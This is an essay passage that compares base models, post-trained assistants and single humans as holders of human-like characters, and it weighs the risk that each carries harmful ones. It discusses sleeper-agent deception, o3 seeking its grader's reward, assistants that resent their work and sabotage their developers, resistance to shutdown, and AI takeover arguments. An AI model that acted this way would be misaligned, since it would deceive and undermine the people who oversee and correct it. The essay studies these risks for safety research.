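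A single disposition can make a person kind to friends and cruel to enemies. Suppose people help friends 95% of the time and enemies 10% of the time, and nine in ten encounters are with friends. They then help in 86.5% of encounters. On the average-tendency reading, a model would help everyone, including enemies, 86.5% of the time. On the likely-writer reading, it would help friends 95% of the time and enemies 10% of the time, so its behaviour towards a user would depend on whether its character regarded the user as a friend or an enemy.

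*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) reports a simple form of this pattern. Fifty-six models completed sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In ordinary web text, the figures were 68% and 69%. Further training on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats made the hostility to "them" several times stronger, and post-trained models generally showed less of both biases. These models are old, and the tone of a sentence is much weaker evidence than an act. The results also don't show whom an assistant would count as "we". It could be its users, its developer, people in general or other AI systems.

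The third case is a trait that divides writers evenly. Suppose half of them always forgive someone who cheats them and half always take revenge. On the frequency reading, a model forgives in half of all conversations. On the average-tendency reading, every speaker is undecided. The shared-core reading gives no prediction, and the package reading gives none until something, such as post-training, selects a character. If that character is forgiving, it should also have other traits of forgiving people.

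The context also has to contain a clue to which kind of writer is speaking. Wu's group replaced some of the training reactions for one negative belief with reactions from the other two. This blurred the belief 6.2 percentage points more than adding neutral reactions did. The questions didn't indicate which belief would come next, so the models couldn't separate the beliefs by speaker.

### Three imagined collections of text

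Imagine three collections, each of a million diary pages. In the first, a million people wrote one page each. In the second, one woman wrote every page, one a day. The third contains a million copies of a single page.

Suppose each of the million writers describes one time they were criticized, and 30% describe losing their temper. Perhaps 30% of people always lose their temper when criticized, or perhaps everyone does so 30% of the time. Neither a person nor a model could tell which from these pages alone.

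The long diary would settle the question about its author, because it records her on good days and bad ones. A model trained on it could learn that she loses her temper with her brother but never at work. If her spelling and politics hardly change, the model would reproduce them on every page. For such fixed traits, the frequency, average-tendency and shared-core readings agree, because the diary has only one author.

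But if the model sees each page separately, it can learn only from what is on the pages. If the woman's moods and opinions varied as much from day to day as they do across a million people, both collections could contain exactly the same pages, and training on either would produce the same model. The number of writers matters only through clues that link one page to another, such as a signature or a mention of yesterday's quarrel.

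A model trained on a million copies of one page mostly learns to recite it. If the page says that its author forgave a rude waiter, the model has one example of forgiveness and no evidence about when the author would have refused. One act doesn't determine what a person would have done in other circumstances, just as a glass that nobody has struck may or may not be fragile. Real training text is closest to the case of the million writers, although bloggers and novelists each write many pages.

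### Where human psychology is a guide

Psychologists might find that a certain share of people return a lost wallet. Under the frequency reading, that share would roughly predict how often a base model's characters return one over many conversations, provided that lost wallets are returned as often in writing as in life. It wouldn't predict what happens in a single conversation, and for assistants it isn't a reliable guide even over many conversations.

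The likely-writer reading allows many more predictions. What psychologists know about a certain kind of person in a certain situation, including how inconsistently people behave across situations, should apply when the model continues that person's words. These predictions are only as good as one's guess about which kind of person the model is imitating, and a few new sentences in the text can change whom it imitates.

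If a model inherits a core of dispositions that people share, findings that hold for nearly everyone should also apply to the model, as long as they don't depend on having a body. People's tendency to return a greeting is a plausible example. Research on sleep loss or ageing would apply only to characters whom the text describes as tired or old. For an assistant, one would also have to check that post-training hasn't changed the tendency in question.

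The package reading is the most useful one for assistants, because it lets us infer traits nobody has measured from traits somebody has. Wu and colleagues used psychology to make this kind of inference, predicting before they ran each task which belief would have the largest effect. Only some of their predictions came true, so psychological theories are more useful for choosing what to test in a model than as a substitute for testing it.

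The other two readings don't support such predictions. Psychologists have never studied a person with everyone's average tendencies. And we have no more reason to expect jealousy from a model that can portray a jealous husband than from a novelist who can.

It is harder to tell whether traits that reinforcement learning strengthens are inherited from humans. Research on students who try to please their examiners could help predict how o3 behaves towards its grader, but only if training built that trait from what the model had already learned about such students.

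## Whether containing every human character is safer than being one human

If we give power to one human who seems decent and that person turns out to be a tyrant, there is nobody else in the system to object. This risk weakens the argument that one decent human is safer than a language model, which can continue anyone's words, including a swindler's or a tyrant's.

### A million conversations

A fair comparison must give the human, the base model and the assistant the same abilities and power. Suppose each handles a million conversations, some involving money, laboratories or weapons. The human is one person copied into a computer so that the same mind can hold every conversation. The base model draws a new character for each conversation. The assistant uses copies of a single character, selected by post-training, for all of them.

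Suppose also that 1% of characters are harmful, meaning they would do serious damage if they could. The human is a single draw, with a 99% chance that all million conversations go well and a 1% chance that all of them go badly. The base model makes a million draws, so about 10,000 of its conversations go badly, almost certainly between 9,700 and 10,300. If post-training picked the assistant's character at random, the assistant would be a single draw, like the human.

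All three cases average 10,000 bad conversations. How the damage adds up determines whether it matters if they come all at once or spread out.

| How the damage adds up | One human, or one assistant copied everywhere | A base model that draws a new character each time |
|---|---|---|
| Each bad conversation does one unit of damage | 10,000 units on average | 10,000 units on average |
| Damage grows with the square of the number of bad conversations | 10 billion units on average | 100 million units on average |
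| Disaster takes at least 100,000 bad conversations | 1% chance of disaster | Practically no chance |
| Each bad conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster | 1% chance of disaster | 99.995% chance |

Whether a base model is safer than a human depends on the kind of harm. A coup needs many accomplices, so a base model's scattered bad characters would probably fail at it. But a single conversation is enough to leak a secret irreversibly, so the base model is far worse than the human at keeping secrets.

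Dearnaley (2024) points out in *Goodbye, Shoggoth* that post-training makes a whole category of helpful characters more likely instead of producing one reliable individual, so a real assistant's character can still vary between conversations. Suppose training has a 1% chance of selecting a harmful character, and even a good assistant slips into a harmful one in 0.1% of conversations. Over a million conversations, a good selection still leads to about 1,000 bad ones, while a harmful selection makes nearly all of them bad. Such an assistant has the same problem as a single human, plus a smaller version of the base model's.

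### Memory and a shared plan

The base model's 10,000 harmful characters never meet, and each exists only as long as its text. Dearnaley compares them to mayflies. They would also want different things, since one may be a petty thief, another a bully and a third a would-be dictator. For each of them there are 99 harmless characters, which could help find and repair the damage. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), similarly argues that if a few copies of a future AI system misbehave on strange inputs, people can use the many others to deal with them. This would not work if every copy had the same harmful character.

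Lasting memory would change this. Suppose the conversations share a file of notes, and each bad conversation leaves a note that turns R other conversations bad on average. The total is then

10,000 × (1 + R + R² + …) = 10,000 / (1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. If R is 0.5, there are 20,000 bad conversations, and if R is 0.9, there are 100,000. Once R reaches 1, the spread stops only when it runs out of conversations or somebody deletes the notes. Harmless characters can leave notes too, which would lower R. But a base model with a shared memory can drift towards the single-draw case even though it started with a million separate draws.

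Copies of one assistant need less communication to cooperate because they have the same aims, and each can guess what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. There are few human examples of this. Marks and colleagues list the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself among the traits that rarely appear in fiction, along with being at ease without lasting memory. A human who was copied would be in the same position. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and clerks, some of whom could refuse an order, but a human with a million copies would not need them.

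### Fourteen pieces of evidence

The 1% figure also doesn't show how quickly a rare character can become likely. Suppose a harmful character has a weight of one in a million when a conversation starts, and each new piece of evidence in the context is text that this character would be e (about 2.72) times as likely to write as the others. Each piece multiplies the character's odds by e, so after n pieces the odds are eⁿ to 999,999.

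| Pieces of evidence | Weight of the harmful character |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 31% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

The odds are even after about 14 pieces of evidence, because the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. A training method that makes the character a thousand times rarer, cutting its weight from one in a million to one in a billion, adds only about seven pieces, which raises the evidence needed by half.

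The calculation assumes a strict mixture and independent pieces of evidence. Real models can change more slowly. Bigelow and colleagues, for example, found that a Llama model gave later evidence less weight than earlier evidence. A network may also never have learned such a rare character, and most conversations contain plenty of evidence against it. Still, nobody has to supply evidence for the character on purpose. A long crime story could contain a good deal of it, and the model's own earlier words also count as evidence of who is speaking.

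The human is different in this respect. If someone gives the human 14 reasons to suspect that they are a tyrant, the observer's opinion of them changes, but the human is the same person as before. In a base model, the same 14 pieces of evidence change who is speaking. (People do behave worse in some situations than in others, but they can't become just anybody.)

### Choosing who gets the job

Developers can choose the assistant's character, although the arithmetic so far treats it as a random draw. An employer has to pick from the people who apply and can change them only a little. According to Marks and colleagues, characters are an especially manageable part of a language model because developers can predict their behaviour by reasoning about them as people, look for their traits inside the network, and add examples of good conduct to the training text. Minder and colleagues' experiments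 suggest that introducing a character during pre-training can help. In *A case for model persona research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk calls the study of characters an especially tractable way to steer how models behave in unfamiliar situations. It expects that preventing malicious characters would reduce the risks of human extinction and of suffering on a vast scale.

Even an imperfect test can help a lot. Suppose 99% of harmless characters pass a test and only 10% of harmful ones do. If 1% of candidates are harmful, about 0.1% of those that pass will be harmful. Several different tests would lower the figure further, unless the remaining harmful characters are good at passing tests. That is likely, because the first test removed the ones that weren't.

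A test also measures only the character the model plays during it. *Can we ever ensure AI alignment if we can only test AI*, a forum post, concludes from this that nobody can make sure that a sufficiently intelligent AI will always share human values. That is right if "make sure" means certainty, but employers can't be certain about new employees either. Developers can test an assistant in thousands of situations, which samples many of the characters it might slip into. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contains a harmful reply, developers can be about 95% confident that the true rate of conversations with one is below 0.1%. This applies only to conversations like those sampled, and the 14 pieces of evidence show how different the rate could be in others.

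### No aims of its own, and familiar faults

If a base model is a simulator with no aims of its own, it has another advantage over the human, because a human could pursue one plan through every conversation. Dearnaley argues that everything manipulative about the model's characters comes from its training text. The same kind of network trained only on decades of weather records would simulate weather, which can't deceive anyone. Deceit may also be easier to spot in a base model's output. When the model writes a story about a deceitful machine, the narrator may describe the deceit, or another character may expose it. Post-training removes this protection, because an assistant's conversations usually have no narrator. Dearnaley also thinks that reinforcement learning makes the system less human and much harder to predict, and would prefer developers to rely on examples written by people.

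When characters go wrong, they may do so in ways people recognise. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. If so, researchers know what to look for and can use the many examples in the training text to find these traits inside a network. Dearnaley adds that societies already have fairly workable remedies for human faults, such as love, salaries, guilt and law enforcement.

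Some of these remedies would work poorly on a language model's characters. A salary or a prison sentence means little to a character that disappears when the conversation ends. Guilt might still work, because it can keep a character from lying now even if that character has no future. Familiar faults are an advantage only if people can do something about them in time, and people haven't always managed to stop megalomaniacs, even though everyone understands what a megalomaniac wants.

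### Characters that training leaves behind

Post-training makes harmful characters less likely but may not remove any of them. A little further training can bring one back, as in emergent misalignment. Dearnaley warns that even if an assistant were free of deceit in 99.99% of cases, nobody could be sure how it would behave in an unusual context. Even in ordinary use, that rate would mean 100 deceitful conversations in every million.

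Dearnaley hoped that one kind of deceit would fade by itself. If a character only pretends to be good during training, training never uses its secret goal, so later changes to the network should gradually overwrite that goal. Dearnaley compares this to a Russian sleeper agent in America who has no contact with Moscow and slowly turns into an ordinary emigrant. But according to a note added to the essay, the paper *Sleeper Agents* looked for this fading and found no perceptible amount at the one setting it tried. The fading may just be very slow, but developers can't rely on it.

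A second danger is that a model combines traits that rarely occur together in people. Suppose 1% of people are malicious and one in 1,000 has dangerous expertise. If the two are unrelated, one person in 100,000 has both. Real experts spent years learning their field, usually among colleagues who would have noticed something wrong, and they have careers to lose. If every character in a model can use all the knowledge in the training text, one character in 100 is both malicious and expert.

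A strict mixture wouldn't have this problem, because its malicious characters would know only what malicious people know. But a language model's characters can use knowledge that the people they portray wouldn't have. For example, GPT-4 calculated the length of a drive to the Moon while playing a five-year-old. Dearnaley notes that characters may or may not use what the model knows, depending on whom they portray. They also may or may not use manipulative tricks such as false confidence, which reinforcement learning can make more common if raters fall for them.

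### Villains and robots

The pool of characters is also worse than the human population in one respect. Dearnaley estimates that a few percent of the people whose text a model learns from are psychopaths, and points out that novelists added villains with exaggerated faults. Fiction is a small part of ordinary web text, but its share can be much larger in the contexts that matter, such as text about artificial beings. Something nearly always goes badly wrong in these stories, from the golem of Prague and Frankenstein's creature to *Rossum's Universal Robots*, often because the humans mistreat their creation and it rebels.

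Dearnaley therefore advised developers in 2024 not to train assistants to call themselves artificial, and suggested the efficient secretary of older fiction as a better model. An assistant trained this way would have to be wrong or dishonest about what it is, which could teach it that lying is acceptable. Marks and colleagues prefer to add stories about AI systems that behave admirably to the training data.

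Fiction also contains many characters who only seem good. A used-car salesman who introduces himself as Honest Joe may be honest, or he may be lying to sell cars. An honest man has little reason to start lying partway through a conversation, but a liar can drop the act at any point and has no reason to resume it. Some people conclude from this that a well-behaved character will sooner or later turn bad. Dearnaley compares the change to radioactive decay, with a rate that depends on how well the moment suits the plot.

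In a strict mixture, the risk doesn't keep growing as the conversation gets longer. If 10% of the characters who introduce themselves as honest are liars, the chance that the one in the conversation ever turns out to be a liar is 10%. Honest replies lower that chance, as long as liars would have lied at least some of the time. A real model might do worse, because each reply could contain an error that changes the character.

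The assistant's situation may itself lead to resentment, since it does what strangers ask at all hours without pay. Marks and colleagues argue that a model may portray the assistant as resentful if the assistant believes people have mistreated it, and that this could lead it to sabotage its developer's work. This could happen even if the assistant has no feelings, since the model only has to predict how someone in that position would behave. They suggest treating the assistant as if it had moral status and avoiding uses that no plausible character would accept. Training it to say that it has no feelings could backfire, because the model may infer that the assistant is hiding them.

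### Whether safe motives have to be human

All this assumes that an assistant's motives are recognisably human. Carlsmith's essay considers what follows if they aren't. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods produce a tangle of strange drives. They say a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with such drives would take over the world and turn it into something humans would find worthless.

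Carlsmith calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, whether or not any human has them. An AI that wanted only paperclips would qualify if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as people do. Human-like motives in this sense are clearly not enough for safety, and Carlsmith argues that they may not be necessary either.

The argument depends on what people want the AI to do. If they want it to rule the world with no one able to correct it, its values have to be almost exactly right, because it will push them to extremes. If they want it to follow instructions safely, it mainly has to refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Suppose one AI refuses to lie because it cares about honesty, and another because it cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty in every training case but differs in some odd cases outside training. The second AI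 is dangerous only if schmonesty permits a lie that would help it do something terrible. Honest people also have slightly different ideas of honesty, and we don't usually distrust them for it.

Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats. A program can identify a cat in an unfamiliar photograph even if its concept of a cat differs somewhat from ours. Asking it to produce the most cat-like image possible is much riskier, because small differences between its concept and ours matter more at the extreme.

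If all the characters in a system refuse to do something, a mixture of them will refuse too, even if no two of them agree about the ideal world. But some of the characters would very much like to seize power, so they may not all refuse to do that.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of an AI's many drives will probably be impossible to satisfy fully, so more power will always be useful to it. Carlsmith replies that an AI could want more power without deciding to take it, because it may also dislike the means, fear the consequences of failure or be content with what it has. A small amount of ambition would lead it to take over only if doing so required almost no effort or risk. The reply is therefore more convincing for AI systems of intermediate ability than for a superintelligence.

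Carlsmith accepts serious difficulties. An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to take over without lying. If its refusals are too weak, it will override them when enough is at stake, and if they are too strong, it may become useless. Strange motives also make its behavior in new situations harder to predict. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that an AI trained to finish tasks would naturally come to treat an order to stop as an obstacle. Carlsmith concludes that relying on powerful AI systems with alien drives might work, but that people should try extremely hard to avoid having to.

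### Whether human likeness lasts as ability grows

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes agrees that today's language models aren't ruthless, and attributes this to their imitating people who mostly aren't ruthless either. Byrnes's worry is about future artificial superintelligence (ASI). An AI that could run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences would have to find the few actions that work among a vast number that don't. Byrnes sees only two ways to do this. The AI can copy people who already know what works, or it can search for actions that achieve its goals.

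Copying can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence would have to rely on searching for what gets results. That kind of search tends to turn harmless rules into ruthless ones. For example, if training penalises the lies that people catch, the AI learns to avoid getting caught.

Byrnes illustrates this by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans, starting in the Stone Age, invented writing, science and industry without outside help. To do the same, the models would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they keep whatever seems right to them, errors build up. If they keep what achieves some objective, more and more of what they know comes from that objective, and the influence of human text fades.

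If a model first learns from 20 trillion tokens of human text and then from 180 trillion tokens of its own experience, the human share of what it has learned from falls to 10%. But that text could have much more than 10% of the influence, just as a person's childhood is a small part of a long life but affects how they interpret everything that comes later.

One commenter on Byrnes's post suggests continuing to train the model's character throughout, so that this training never shrinks to a negligible share of the total. The commenter adds that people usually choose goals that fit values they already have, and often notice when success at a goal conflicts with those values. Another argues that reinforcement learning could produce an AI that searches for results but wants roughly what humans want, because it started from human text. Byrnes doubts that any of this would hold up through centuries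 of learning without human input.

Later events have weakened one part of this argument. Byrnes wrote in February 2026 that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation. Later that year, models proved long-open conjectures for which there were no human proofs to imitate. A proof is much less than a new science, but the gap between imitation and discovery now looks smaller than the argument requires.

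The evidence on ruthlessness is more favourable to Byrnes. o3's growing tendency to seek its grader's reward is the kind of change his argument predicts. But that training run included no safety training, so it doesn't show what happens when developers also keep training the character.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (Bostock, 2026) is similarly pessimistic, though it accepts that post-training selects a character. A good character can make a system safer both when the system comes up with possible actions and when it judges them. In one example, a robot is making coffee and a baby is between it and the coffee machine. A friendly character is unlikely to think of kicking the baby out of the way, and would reject the idea if it came up.

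Neither protection is reliable for a superintelligence, because the training text contains no benevolent superintelligence to imitate. It would face choices for which people have no concepts. Bostock uses invented words to illustrate this, asking what a virtuous assistant of 2026 would think about "plorking humanity's greenge". The assistant would have to extend its values to such cases after being rewarded many times for solving programming and mathematics problems. Humans who became superintelligent in a way they approved of would presumably extend theirs by learning new facts and having time to reflect on them. Bostock expects these different processes to produce different values. In a comment, the essay's author compares this to firing a paintball at a wall in the dark and having a friend shoot an arrow at the same wall, which will probably miss the paint.

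The replies to Bostock's essay raise three main points:

- Humans have never met a kind superintelligence either. If they improved their own brains, they might damage their values in the process, so it is unfair to compare the assistant with an ideal form of human growth that nobody has described.
- Traits that training has reinforced should mostly persist. A model is unlikely to notice one day that it has become superintelligent and then work out a new personality. The greater danger is a character that resented its work all along and stops hiding this once it has enough power.
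- Developers could use human-level characters to do the research on making a superintelligence safe. The training text contains plenty of conscientious researchers, so these characters would need no extrapolation.

The third reply avoids more of the problem than the others, but it works only if the researchers can refuse. Another commenter hopes that such characters would refuse to build a superintelligence without a plan for making it safe. Bostock expects that a developer would retrain any model that refused on moral grounds, and that the drive to keep writing code would remain after every round of training.

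### How far an ordinary human could be trusted

Bostock's comparison assumes that human values would survive an enormous increase in power, but some arguments for distrusting AI suggest that those values might not. *An even deeper atheism*, an earlier essay by Carlsmith, considers the idea that even slightly wrong values produce a worthless outcome when pursued to an extreme. If small errors are fatal in an AI, then small differences between people should be dangerous too. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith says that the usual arguments would apply even to differences between one person's values at different times. An obvious reply is that AI systems differ from people much more than people differ from each other. Carlsmith also mentions exceptions, such as someone who cares how things turn out by other people's standards.

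The commenters on Byrnes's post disagree sharply about how an ordinary person would behave. One of them puts sociopaths at about 10% of the population, well above Dearnaley's few percent for psychopaths, and thinks that many other people are ruthless when they can get away with it. The same commenter is still fairly optimistic about a person with complete control of a superintelligence, because that person, unlike past rulers, wouldn't have to worry about losing power or dying. Helping everybody would require almost no sacrifice, so the ruler would only have to be slightly more kind than cruel. Another commenter finds this far too hopeful and points out that a majority might once have voted to "cure" gay and transgender people by rewriting their minds, which suggests that even a ruler who sincerely meant well could do terrible harm.

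The 1% in the original comparison isn't fixed, because the share of characters who would do serious harm depends on how much power they have. Suppose it is 1% for people with ordinary jobs and 20% for people with unlimited power. A single human ruler would then bring a 20% chance of disaster. If a base model's characters each had only the power of an ordinary job, 1% of its conversations would still go badly, but no single character could do much damage. Some of the safety that seems to come from having many characters would therefore come from dividing up power, and a million different humans with limited power would provide it too. Many people believe that such a balance of power protects against flawed values. Carlsmith thinks this view may have some merit but hasn't seen a strong account of why it would work.

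Carlsmith also suggests that today's assistants may already be closer to some ideals of human virtue than many humans, or that developers could easily make them so. For example, they are patient and rarely hold a grudge. But they earned this reputation mostly in situations where they had little power to abuse, as did nearly every human with a good reputation.
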